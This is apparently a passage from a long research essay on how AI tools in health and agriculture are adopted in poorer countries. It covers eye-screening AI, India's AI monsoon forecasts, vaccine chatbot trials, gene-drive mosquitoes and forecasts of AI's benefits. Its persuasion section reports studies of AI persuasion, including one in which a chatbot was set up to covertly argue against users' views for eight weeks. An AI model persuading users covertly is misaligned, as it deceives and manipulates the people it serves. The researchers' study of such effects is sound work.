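The history of remote screening suggests that the camera and the extra work matter more for adoption than who reads the image. For years before there was a billing code for AI screening, clinics could photograph a patient's eyes and send the images to a specialist. Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening* reports that, in a national claims database, providers outside eye care did this 11,603 times in 2011 and 33,392 times in 2020. Use nearly tripled but was still tiny. The two billing codes for this service paid about $16 and $37 in 2019. AI replaces the specialist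 and gives a result during the visit, but someone still has to notice that the patient is due for an exam, take a usable photograph, record the result and arrange the referral.

Companies are now working on those steps. In 2026 Aeye Health, a competitor, expanded a version built into Epic, a widely used medical records system. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*, which relies on the company's press release, reports that staff can order the exam in Epic, use a portable camera and get the result in under a minute. Clinics also have a reason to use it besides the fee, because health plans are scored on the share of diabetic patients who get an eye exam. It is too early for published claims data to show the effect.

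### Thailand and Bangladesh

Google ran into similar problems in Thailand, where nurses already photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away to be read, which sometimes took weeks. Google's software was meant to give an answer in minutes. Its researchers watched nurses use it in 11 clinics and published their findings in 2020. The software was trained on good images, and it rejected about a fifth of those the nurses took, often in rooms that weren't dark enough. Slow internet connections held up the queue. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part, because a positive result meant a trip to a distant hospital.

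Better technique and equipment can fix the first two problems. In a later study (2022) of nearly 8,000 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, the software was about as accurate as retina specialists. In 2024 Google licensed it to companies in India and Thailand, with a goal of six million free screenings over ten years. That averages 600,000 a year, less than 1% of the number of people with diabetes in India alone. The journey to the hospital is harder to fix, because patients who get faster results still have to travel to see a specialist.

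AI screening suited the problem at an eye clinic in Bangladesh, where patients had already come but specialists did not have time to see them all quickly. Researchers randomly assigned 105 clinic days to run with or without the same software that American regulators had authorized. On AI days, patients whom the software cleared could finish their visit without seeing the specialist. Specialists completed 1.59 visits an hour on those days, about 40% more than the 1.14 they completed on the others.

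The gain is large and easy to count, although the lead researcher founded the company that makes the software. It is measured by how many patients a specialist sees, not by how many keep their sight. A clinic with spare appointments or few diabetic patients would gain much less. The specialist's time was the binding constraint in Bangladesh, whereas many American clinics lack the camera or a routine for using it.

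### What farmers did with a forecast

The monsoon, which arrives over India from about June, waters the crops of the country's main growing season. A farmer who sows after the first showers may lose the seedlings if a dry spell follows, and one who waits too long gets a shorter season. The national weather service, the India Meteorological Department (IMD), has long predicted when the rains will reach Kerala, on the southern tip, but their arrival date there has little correlation with when they reach the rest of the country.

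Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, tested whether a better forecast changes what farmers do. They randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana, a state in south-central India, to get a local forecast about 40 days before the rains, an insurance policy that paid out if the rains were late, or neither. A respected agricultural research institute delivered the forecast so that farmers would believe it.

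The forecast told all the farmers who received it that the monsoon would arrive at about the usual time. Whether this was good or bad news depended on when they had expected it. The researchers had therefore asked farmers beforehand when they thought the rains would come, and compared those who received the forecast with farmers in the control villages who had expected the same timing.

| Compared with similar farmers without the forecast | Had expected early rains (bad news) | Had expected average timing | Had expected late rains (good news) |
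|---|---|---|---|
| Land farmed | 22% less | No change | 21% more |
| Spending on the farm | About 10% less (uncertain) | No change | 31% more |
| Harvest | 25% less | No change | 22% more (uncertain) |
| Farm profit | About $400 less | No clear change | No clear change |

Farmers who got good news were also 33% more likely to plant cash crops, which earn more but suffer more from late rains. Those who got bad news seem to have turned to work outside farming, though the figures are imprecise. Insurance changed investment by about as much as the forecast did, but it gave farmers no information about whether to expand or cut back, and it costs far more to provide.

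The profit figures don't show a clear benefit from the forecast. Farmers who cut back earned 40% less from their farms, and those who expanded earned no more. Burlig and colleagues point to heavy floods in July, which the forecast didn't cover. The floods destroyed more of the expanding farmers' valuable crops. Among farmers whom the floods missed, profits rose and fell with investment. That analysis is reasonable, but the researchers had not planned it in advance.

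Across all farmers with the forecast, food consumption per person rose 7%. A combined measure of well-being also rose slightly, though the increase was barely statistically significant. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that back-testing over fifty years suggests the forecast is right about 73% of the time. Because the trial covered a single season, it can't show what happens to farmers' trust or savings in the roughly one year in four when the forecast is wrong.

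### The $560, and whether AI made the forecast

The most quoted result of the trial is a saving of up to $560 per farmer, which EPIC India, part of the University of Chicago, attributes to the World Bank's report on AI. The figure is weak because Burlig and colleagues call the estimated increase in net savings imprecise and treat net savings as one of several measures of household finances. EPIC India also says that some farmers cut their costs by up to a third when the forecast was favorable, but in the trial, the farmers who got good news spent about a third more.

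The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany and doesn't seem to have involved AI. Using a method published in 2016, the institute monitors temperature and humidity in certain regions for signs that the atmosphere is about to tip into the monsoon. So the trial is evidence about what farmers do with a credible early forecast, whether or not it comes from AI.

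Farmers in Telangana heard about the rains 40 days ahead from an organization they trusted. The 38 million farmers who got AI forecasts in 2025 were in other states and heard by text, at most four weeks ahead. Multiplying $560 by 38 million, which gives about $21 billion, would therefore be a mistake.

### How the AI forecast works

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) built the monsoon forecasts that India's agriculture ministry sent out in 2025, and describe the work in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They first asked what baseline a forecast has to beat. Forecasters usually use the average onset date from past years, but a farmer who sees no monsoon on June 26 already has more information than that average provides.

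In their example, from an area at about the latitude of Mumbai, the chance that the rains start in the week after June 26 is 9%, based on rainfall records. If the rains haven't come by June 26, the chance rises to 42%. The two figures imply that the rains start after June 26 in about 21% of years. If they haven't started by then, only those years count, and 9 out of 21 is roughly 42%.

Beyond one week ahead, the AI weather models alone did not improve on this simple calculation by enough for Aitken and colleagues to think their forecasts worth sending to farmers. They therefore combined the calculation with rainfall predictions from two AI models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A statistical model fitted to past seasons sets how much weight each source gets, depending on how far ahead the forecast looks. When the AI models predict a wet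 week on a date when early rains often do not last, the combined forecast discounts that prediction.

The combined forecast's errors were about 15% smaller than the simple calculation's one week ahead. Its advantage shrank for longer-range forecasts but lasted to four weeks ahead, or to three in a test on seasons from 1965 to 1978. Aitken and colleagues measured error by the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so a confident wrong forecast counts as a larger error than a cautious wrong one.

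The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecast had predicted the pause, and its errors were about 20% smaller than those of the historical average. That margin overstates the forecast's skill, since the average did unusually badly that year. The forecasts covered squares more than 200 kilometers across, too coarse for a single village. In seven of the 28 squares, the rains had begun before the first message went out, by the definition of onset that matters for crops.

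Each message gave probabilities and left the decision to the farmer. Aitken and colleagues argue that a 30% chance of a false start may be too much for a family that lives off one field but acceptable for one with a salary, and the forecaster can't know each family's situation.

### Did farmers act on the messages?

In 2024 India sent monsoon onset forecasts to 850,000 farmers in Telangana, according to *Scaling Insights* by Precision Development, a nonprofit that sends farmers advice by phone. A year later, about 38 million farmers in 13 states received them. The government already had farmers' phone numbers from programs such as PM-Kisan, which provides income support, so reaching more of them mostly meant sending more texts.

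The government's Press Information Bureau says that 31–52% of surveyed farmers adjusted their sowing or land preparation because of the forecasts. If that held for everyone who was texted a forecast, 12 to 20 million farmers changed their plans. But farmers phoned about a government service may answer politely rather than accurately, as stove owners in Orissa seem to have done, and the surveys had no comparison group to show how many would have changed their plans anyway.

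Odisha is also the site of a better test. The state randomly chose 57 areas where farmers got the forecast by both text and recorded voice call, while farmers in about 60 others got only texts. Researchers surveyed 2,058 farmers in August 2025 and planned to ask about yields and sales the following February, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials. Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* lists the experiment as completed but gives no results. Since both groups got texts, the trial will measure the effect of adding a voice call, which matters for farmers who can't read, but not the effect of the forecast itself.

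Aitken and colleagues argue that a single season's yields and profits are the wrong test of a forecast's value. Drought-tolerant seed may produce a smaller harvest in a good year and still be a sensible purchase, because it protects against a bad one. The researchers propose checking whether farmers change their decisions, since farmers who understand a forecast would do so only if it helped them. The argument depends on farmers understanding the message. With 38 million texts, some will have mistaken a probability for a certainty, and their changed plans would also count as a success.

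### The 2026 season

In May 2026 the IMD launched its own AI monsoon forecast. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that it covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in 15 states and one territory, is updated every Wednesday, and extends up to four weeks ahead, with a stated error of about four days. The agriculture ministry helped plan it and passes the forecasts to farmers. Most AI pilots never reach the point where a public agency runs the tool as part of its normal work.

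The IMD had expected the rains to reach Kerala by May 26, but they arrived about five days after its four-day margin had passed (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026). This was the traditional Kerala forecast, so its error is weak evidence about the new system. The season's rainfall was 13% below normal, India's first monsoon drought in nine years (Sharma, *Monsoon-2026*, 2026).

No evaluation of the new forecasts seems to be out yet. Even accurate forecasts would have been of limited help, because the damage came partly from a long break in the rains in August, well after farmers had sown. In July, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) warned in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* that weak local advice and limited irrigation were putting small farmers under strain. A farmer who learns that the rains will be late can delay sowing or choose another crop, but cannot water a field that has no well.

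### Why pilots rarely become routine

India's monsoon forecasts are an exception to what people in the field call "pilotitis", in which pilots never lead to wide use. In 2012 Uganda's government halted new trials of health services by phone because so many charities were asking to test overlapping tools that couldn't exchange data, according to Fairless, who writes about AI in development. Most of the phone health pilots never led to wide use.

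AI shows signs of repeating this pattern. Fairless cites a survey of community health worker programs run by nonprofits, in which about 60% used an AI tool but only one of 28 programs reported meaningful integration with the public health system. Two-thirds of the organizations said the systems they worked in weren't ready for AI.

Money is one reason some AI tools don't move from trial to routine use. *From pilot to policy* (2026), an opinion article, describes AI tools in Kenya and Rwanda that detected tuberculosis well, but hospitals struggled to pay for software subscriptions and data storage after the grants ran out. A donor pays for a year, and a health ministry then has to find the same money every year from a budget that already falls short. The article doesn't give the number of pilots that ended this way, but the problem resembles that of Indian families who couldn't keep buying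 gas refills.

Lack of evidence is another obstacle to adoption, as the World Bank's 0.2% figure for studies of AI's effects on patients or care suggests. The Bangladesh trial is one of these rare studies, since it measured how many patients specialists could see.

The 0.2% leaves a health minister with little evidence for a decision. A minister who knows that a program reads scans as well as a specialist still doesn't know how many people will keep their sight, or whether the money would do more good spent on nurses. The low share doesn't mean that the tools fail, and many of the other articles describe how to build an algorithm, so nobody would expect them to report patients' health. But research teams also have less incentive to study patients' health, because they can publish an accuracy result in months, while a health trial takes years and may find nothing.

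The monsoon forecasts avoided the money problem because each additional text costs very little and a ministry was sending the texts from the start. Evidence is still a problem, because India expanded the service in 2026 without waiting for the results of the Odisha trial.

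## What the cases share and which barriers AI could lower

Farmers got India's monsoon forecasts because a ministry already had their phone numbers, while American clinics that wanted AI eye exams needed a camera and someone to operate it. The table rates seven barriers of this kind in twelve of the cases. "Binding" marks the barrier that most limited use at the time, and a question mark means the evidence leaves real doubt. "Weak gain" covers benefits that users find small, slow or hard to notice. Delivery capacity includes staff, equipment and supplies.

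| Case | Information | Price | Weak gain for the user | Providers' beliefs and incentives | Trust | Delivery capacity | Approval or politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORS in India | Low | Low | Some | **Binding** | Low | Some | Low |
| Hib vaccine reaching poor countries | **Binding?** | Some | Some | Low | Low | Some | Some |
| Children who get no vaccines | Low | Low | Some | Some | Some | **Binding** | Some |
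| Improved wood stoves in Orissa and Uganda | Low | Some | **Binding** | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Hepatitis C pills in the United States | Some | **Binding?** | Low | Some | Low | Some | Some |
| Hepatitis C pills in Egypt from 2017 | **Binding** | Low | Low | Low | Low | Some | Low |
| Bed nets sold for a fee in Kenya | Low | **Binding** | Low | Low | Low | Some | Some |
| Mobile internet in sub-Saharan Africa | Low | **Binding?** | Some | Low | Low | Some | Low |
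| Lenacapavir in Africa in 2026 | Low | Low | Some | Low | Low | **Binding** | Some |
| AI Consult in Nairobi | Low | Some | Some | **Binding?** | Low | Low | Low |
| AI eye exams in the United States | Low | Some | Some | Some | Low | **Binding?** | Low |
| Monsoon forecasts in India before 2025 | **Binding?** | Low | Low | Low | Low | Some | Some |

These ratings are judgments. Experiments tested the suspected barriers directly for ORS and bed nets, but most of the other ratings rely on comparisons between places or over time. Hib vaccine gets a question mark because the campaign to inform officials overlapped with the arrival of a combined shot and new suppliers. Price can't be the whole explanation for hepatitis C, because even well-insured older patients in the United States often went uncured. Smartphones are clearly too expensive for the poorest Africans, but some people with more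 money may not want mobile internet. At Penda's clinics, patients' reluctance to pay for tests may have mattered as much as officers' responses to the alerts. American clinics lacked cameras for AI eye exams and were also unsure what they would be paid for them. Indian farmers changed their plans when they got a forecast, but their profits didn't clearly rise, so a lack of forecasts may not have been what kept their incomes low.

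### Missing facts

In every row where missing information was the main barrier to adoption, people lacked a fact about their own situation rather than knowledge of the remedy. Health ministries didn't know how much Hib disease their countries had, infected Egyptians didn't know they carried the virus, and farmers didn't know when the rains would come. Disease studies, blood tests and local forecasts could provide these facts, but general advice could not.

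In seven of the twelve rows, the main barrier to use was a decision or shortage on the supply side, at a provider, insurer, ministry, clinic or factory, so convincing patients would have achieved little. Trust and politics aren't binding in any row, partly because most rows describe whole countries. But refusal was clearly binding in Kano during the polio boycott, and probably is in Gaines County, Texas.

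Easing one barrier often exposed another. Cheap pills cured the Egyptians who knew they were infected, but the program then ran short of diagnosed patients. Free nets removed the price barrier in Kenya, but someone still has to replace the nets every few years. If an AI tool removes one barrier, the next may therefore limit its benefits.

### What AI does to each barrier

In *What does AI progress mean for health systems*, Kudymowa compared common problems in poorer countries' health systems with what AI can do now or might do within two to five years. Kudymowa, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, which advises charitable funders, concluded that AI helps most with informational or administrative problems and least with physical or political ones. The review was quick and not systematic, but most of the cases in the table fit its conclusion.

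Of the barriers, AI looks best suited to lowering lack of information, provided it supplies the local fact people are missing. A program that reads X-rays or predicts rain can do this, while a chatbot that explains ORS mostly repeats what parents have already heard. But a model that is accurate in one place may be less accurate in another. In South Africa, a tuberculosis model that had passed tests elsewhere caught only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays, according to Under Development. The developers of a skin disease app reported roughly 70% accuracy, but when researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five guesses included the right diagnosis only 17% of the time.

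AI can also help with administration, such as deciding which patients to call. Gavi's *How adaptive AI is helping stretched health systems do more with less* describes an Indian program that sends pregnant women weekly voice messages, which many stop listening to. Software learned to identify the women who would benefit most from a call from a person, and in a seven-week study of 23,000 women, 31% fewer dropped out. The article comes from a company that develops such software, and the 31% figure measures listening, not health. Similar software could help health departments follow up the many Americans whose laboratory records show hepatitis C but no cure, though it wouldn't help when an insurer refuses to pay.

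AI lowers the price of advice. Kudymowa cites a fall of more than 99% in two years in the cost of running a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT. Cheaper advice doesn't make cooking gas or bed nets cheaper. Cheaper drug discovery might not make drugs cheaper either, because prices also depend on patents and competition. The price of hepatitis C pills fell from tens of thousands of dollars to under $100 in Egypt without any change in the drug.

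An AI adviser would do little to change the beliefs and incentives of Indian providers, who already know about ORS. A phone assistant that told parents to ask for ORS might do more, and researchers could test it with actors, as they did before.

Delivery capacity is harder for AI to improve. AI can shorten paperwork and predict when a clinic will run out of a drug, but it can't give injections. Kudymowa warns that it can also move a bottleneck, when screening finds more patients than clinics can treat. Under Development makes a similar point about breast cancer. About 90% of American patients survive for five years, compared with 40% in South Africa, and AI that finds tumors earlier may do little to close that gap where chemotherapy and radiotherapy machines are scarce. This may be too pessimistic, because surgery alone can cure some early cancers, though patients would still need access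 to a surgeon.

For approval and politics, the Center for Global Development's *Fixer or Shaper* distinguishes two roles AI could play in health aid. A "Fixer" solves operational problems and leaves power where it is, while a "Shaper" changes who decides and on what basis. Software that prepares a country's application for vaccine funding would be a Fixer. More than half of countries waited at least a year to introduce a vaccine after Gavi had agreed to pay. AI could probably speed up the paperwork, but not a minister's decision about what to do first.

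### Chatbots and vaccines

The remaining barrier is trust. A chatbot can answer a worried parent at any hour, and several trials have tested whether this increases vaccination. They measure whether people say they will vaccinate and whether they do, two outcomes that are easy to confuse.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children, as far as they knew, had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of almost all cervical cancer. Some parents spent at least three minutes talking with GPT-4o, which was told the parent's main objection and instructed to encourage vaccination. Others read official leaflets for at least three minutes, and the rest got nothing.

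*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 180 Chinese school classes. Parents in half the classes could use a chatbot for two weeks. It combined GPT-4 with information that public health experts had checked, and staff sent parents the link every four days.

Two trials in Hong Kong used simpler chatbots with prepared answers. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with standard videos among 374 people aged 65 or over, who could get the vaccine free. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied 610 South Asian residents. Its chatbot also let users contact trained staff, and the comparison group had to wait for access.

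| Trial and vaccine | Intention to vaccinate | Actual vaccination (chatbot vs. comparison) |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV | Rose at first, but no more than with leaflets; no effect by day 45 | No detectable effect |
| Hou and colleagues, HPV | No detectable effect | 1.3% vs. 0.1%, plus appointments for 5.8% vs. 1.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, pneumococcal | 55% vs. 49% intended to or already had | 29.4% vs. 18.7% |
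| Wong and colleagues, influenza | Rose | 68.0% vs. 2.0% |
| Wong and colleagues, COVID-19 | Rose at first, uncertain later | 2.3% vs. 0.7%, possibly chance |

In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, the leaflets did at least as well as the chatbot and still had a small effect on intentions after 45 days. More parents gave up partway through in the two chatbot groups (39 and 33) than in the leaflet group (9). "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the senior researcher, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). The trial may have missed a small rise in vaccination, because it recruited fewer parents than planned and 45 days is a short time to arrange an appointment.

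In the Chinese trial, the chatbot got many parents to consult a health professional about the vaccine, but price and supply probably then stopped most of them. Of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group, 635 (49%) had a consultation, compared with 18% in the other group. But only 17 daughters in the chatbot group had been vaccinated when the two weeks ended, compared with one in the other group. Families had to pay $48 a dose for a Chinese vaccine or $183 for an imported one that protects against more strains. Many preferred the imported one, which often had a waiting list of six months or longer. The appointments may still lead to vaccinations, but they are based on parents' own reports.

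The largest gains in actual vaccination came from the Hong Kong programs, which used prepared answers. Wang and colleagues' chatbot told people who were ready for the vaccine which nearby hospitals offered it and asked them to choose a time and place, which is more like a reminder than an argument. Wong and colleagues' result for influenza is so much larger than any other that it needs replication before health agencies rely on it. Their chatbot also helped with booking, but it hardly changed COVID-19 vaccination, possibly because the roughly 77% of participants who said they had had COVID-19 in the past year saw little to gain.

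Larger campaigns may achieve less per person. In *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, an interactive chatbot raised vaccination by about one percentage point more than a one-way reminder did, which still meant 824 extra doses in four weeks.

People who consult chatbots on their own may get different answers than people in trials do. *AI Health Chatbot Users More Likely To Believe Vaccine Myths* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports a poll which found that American adults who regularly use AI for health advice are more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. The poll can't show whether chatbots spread the claims or people who already doubt vaccines are more likely to consult chatbots.

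### Persuading people and getting them to act

Research on political persuasion may explain why intentions and actions don't always change together. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about a cause for about seven minutes. In one experiment, this made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Another experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and those that changed opinions most were no better at getting signatures (correlation 0.05). Filling the conversation with facts worked well for changing opinions but got the fewest signatures of eight strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

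The HPV trials fit this pattern. Most parents in Sehgal and colleagues' trial were unconvinced at the start, and the chatbot changed what they said they would do. About 74% of the Chinese parents in the chatbot group were already willing, and the chatbot got some of them to act. Chatbots may therefore be most effective among people who want a vaccine but haven't got around to it. But signing a petition is easy, and Hackenburg and colleagues say future research should test harder choices such as vaccination. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides some evidence that AI can persuade people to give up something of value. It reports that AI outperformed professional canvassers, including at getting people to donate real money to charity.

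The participants in these studies were paid to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single openly persuasive conversation. The subject rarely came up, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

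A vaccine chatbot would be open about its purpose, so the smaller figure doesn't apply directly. But a chatbot can only persuade people who use it. Chinese parents got a link from their child's school every four days, whereas a public health agency would have to attract users itself. Parents who think vaccination is a government plot have little reason to open a government chatbot.

### Leaving people with less to do

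Another approach is to change the remedy so that people have fewer chances to miss a step. Lenacapavir replaces 365 pills a year with two injections. A single-dose HPV vaccine would remove the need for a second appointment. If 90% of girls returned for that appointment, a tenth of those who started a two-dose schedule would not finish it. At Chinese prices, a single dose would also save a family at least $48. It would not help girls who never get the first dose.

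Using AI to design drugs that are easier to distribute and take may be better than using it only to raise efficacy. In the invented example at the start, wider coverage added far more benefit than perfect efficacy did. A vaccine that needs one dose instead of two, or no refrigeration, could reach more people even if it were no more effective.

Gene-drive mosquitoes would go furthest, because households would not have to do anything. In allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026), Dickson Lwetoijera of Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute explains that the researchers aim to alter mosquitoes so that they can't transmit malaria. Normally a mosquito passes an altered gene on one chromosome to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies the alteration to the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it and it can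 spread through the wild population. This could protect people outdoors, where nets and indoor spraying don't help, and it wouldn't rely on insecticides. allAfrica quotes a claim that insecticide resistance is the biggest single reason progress against malaria has stalled since 2015.

Gene drives in mosquitoes would remove the need for each household to act, but they would make trust and approval much more important. A family can take down a bed net, but it can't opt out of altered mosquitoes, and neither can a village whose neighbors agree to a release. A release would also be very hard to reverse once the alteration had spread. Kano's refusal of polio vaccine in 2003 put other countries at risk, and with a gene drive one country's consent could commit its neighbors, because mosquitoes cross borders. *Malaria control*, a November 2026 explainer from SciDev.Net, covers the dispute over who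 should control the risks, rules and use of gene drives in Africa.

Rosen's *Mosquitoes are a choice* argues that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people need the courage to use it. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. Waiting for evidence on gene drives seems right, because stoves that did well in the laboratory disappointed in people's homes. Research on other altered mosquitoes is also at an early stage, and LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* describes a study meant to inform larger ones.

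If the mosquitoes worked, delaying them would lead to more deaths, but existing tools can achieve a lot in the meantime. Malaria deaths in Burkina Faso fell by 44% between 2024 and 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). A local charity director credits the combined efforts of everyone working on malaria there.

### Will AI attract what it needs?

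*Under Development* argues that poor countries will gain less from AI than rich ones because they lack the other things needed to make good use of it. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. In a 2024 survey, only 5% of doctors in Bangladesh kept digital patient records. Organizations also have trouble acting on good advice. In a randomized trial with Indian textile firms, free hands-on consulting raised productivity by 17%, but most firms never adopted freely available practices on their own.

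Under Development argues that several of the complements a technology needs, such as electricity, are usually missing at once, so supplying one brings little benefit. It adds that electricity has been useful for 140 years and hundreds of millions of Africans still don't have it. These points respond to the usual argument that a useful enough technology attracts its own complements. On that view, investors would have a strong reason to supply electricity if it were all that stood between a country and large gains from AI.

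The benefit of removing one barrier depends on which others remain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI tool needs power, internet and a trained user, and each is available at half of clinics, independently of the others. Then one clinic in eight can use the tool. Supplying power to every clinic raises this to one in four, adding internet raises it to one in two, and adding training raises it to all of them. Whoever pays for the first improvement gets the smallest return. But clinics that lack one of these probably lack the others too. If half have all three and half have none, half can use the tool now, but supplying only power would not help the rest.

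Still, the reply is partly right. Mobile phone towers were built because callers paid for them. AI that works by text message can use the phones people already have, as the monsoon forecasts did. AI that needs a working clinic is more like electricity. In *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails*, Mateen argues that African health AI depends as much on dull infrastructure as on bold investment.

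Developers can also make tools that depend less on local infrastructure. A Rethink Priorities report for the funder Coefficient Giving listed 60 barriers to launching AI projects in poorer countries. The main ones included a lack of local data, poor infrastructure, regulation, and what users can afford. The report recommends software that works offline rather than subsidized internet connections. It rates only 8 of 23 possible solutions as likely to be promising, and the researchers had at least medium confidence in only one, adapting existing models to languages such as Swahili. These ratings are the researchers' own beliefs, and their interviews may have missed projects that failed before launch.

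### Does growth matter more than medical AI?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that the main limit on medicine is the size of the world economy. Nobody could have built a modern MRI scanner in 1925, however much they spent on medical research. It needs liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and fast computers, which other industries made available later. Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it helped few patients until wartime investment in the 1940s made mass production possible. Refrigeration, developed for food, kept vaccines cold. Barnett and colleagues therefore expect AI to help medicine most by doing many kinds of work and so growing the whole economy. They have a commercial interest in this view, since their company, Mechanize, works on automating software engineering.

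Their examples are mostly about making new technologies possible, but growth also helps pay for adopting existing ones. Families with more money can buy gas refills and smartphones, and governments with more revenue can hire nurses and replace bed nets. Price or delivery capacity is the main barrier in half of the table's rows, so growth could help in many of those cases. Medical AI would not provide that money directly.

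But the growth would have to reach the people who lack these things. According to Under Development, AI currently raises productivity most in office work, while about 57% of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture. The counterargument is that making each skilled worker more productive matters more in these countries because skilled workers are so scarce. A radiologist who can read twice as many scans helps more in a country with ten radiologists than in one with thousands, provided the patients can then get treatment.

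Money also does little to lower some barriers. Children with diarrhea in rich households are only slightly more likely to get ORS than those in poor ones. The United States could afford hepatitis C treatment more easily than Egypt, but Egypt treated a much larger share of its patients.

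## How forecasts of AI benefits should count adoption

Forecasts of what AI will do for health and incomes use different starting points. Some forecasters count from the day powerful AI exists, and at least one bank counts from the day most businesses already use it. For both ORS and hepatitis B vaccine, the delay between having the solution and using it widely was longer than the period most of these forecasts cover.

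### From what date?

The best-known optimistic forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His forecast starts when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He guesses that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He thinks that in the same period "maybe 50%" of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries.

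Amodei has not changed his dates. In 2024 he wrote that on an aggressive timeline the cures would come 7 to 12 years later, between 2031 and 2036. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he expected AI to help cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years, which is the same period. *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he made a similar forecast for four diseases in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's share offering. A company selling shares has an interest in optimism, though his forecast predates the sale by two years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also said that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade.

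Amodei's essay is more careful about limits than its headline numbers are. He lists limits that more intelligence can't quickly remove: the speed at which cells and animals grow, data that don't exist yet, systems too chaotic to predict, physical laws, and human laws, habits and governments, which change slowly. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. But he makes an exception for medicine, arguing that drugs are hard to develop but "generally are successfully deployed and used" afterwards. Hepatitis C pills fit that claim poorly. By 2024, eleven years after the first approval, about 20% of the people who had needed them had been treated.

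The World Bank's forecast of a century's progress in a decade depends on governments closing the gaps in power, internet access, skills and institutions, which will be hard. More than two-thirds of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack dependable internet. About 600 million people in the region lack electricity, and the World Bank and its partners aim to connect 300 million of them by 2030. Without an estimate of how likely governments are to close these gaps, the forecast describes what is possible and can't be turned into an expected benefit.

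Goldman Sachs economists forecast in 2023 that generative AI could raise global output by 7% over ten years. According to Cunningham (2025), those ten years begin after widespread adoption. If businesses took 15 years to adopt AI widely, the gain would come between years 15 and 25. A reader who counted from today would then expect the gain 15 years too early, even if the forecast were right.

### The argument that diffusion sets the pace

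Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasters should pay most attention to the wait for adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan divides the path from development to adoption into four stages: researchers build a capability, companies turn it into a product, individuals start using it, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limit on speed, and a better model directly speeds up only the first.

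Having access to a tool is different from using it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

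These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and one of them also supports the other side. Use of the reasoning models jumped once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user. People had failed to pick the better models from a menu rather than rejected them, and the design change removed most of that lag at once.

A critic writing as oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't follow, because AI's effects may arrive gradually at first without AI being continuous with earlier technologies. The blogger Scott Alexander puts more weight on AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles to using AI lie outside the software, so improving the software can't remove them. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

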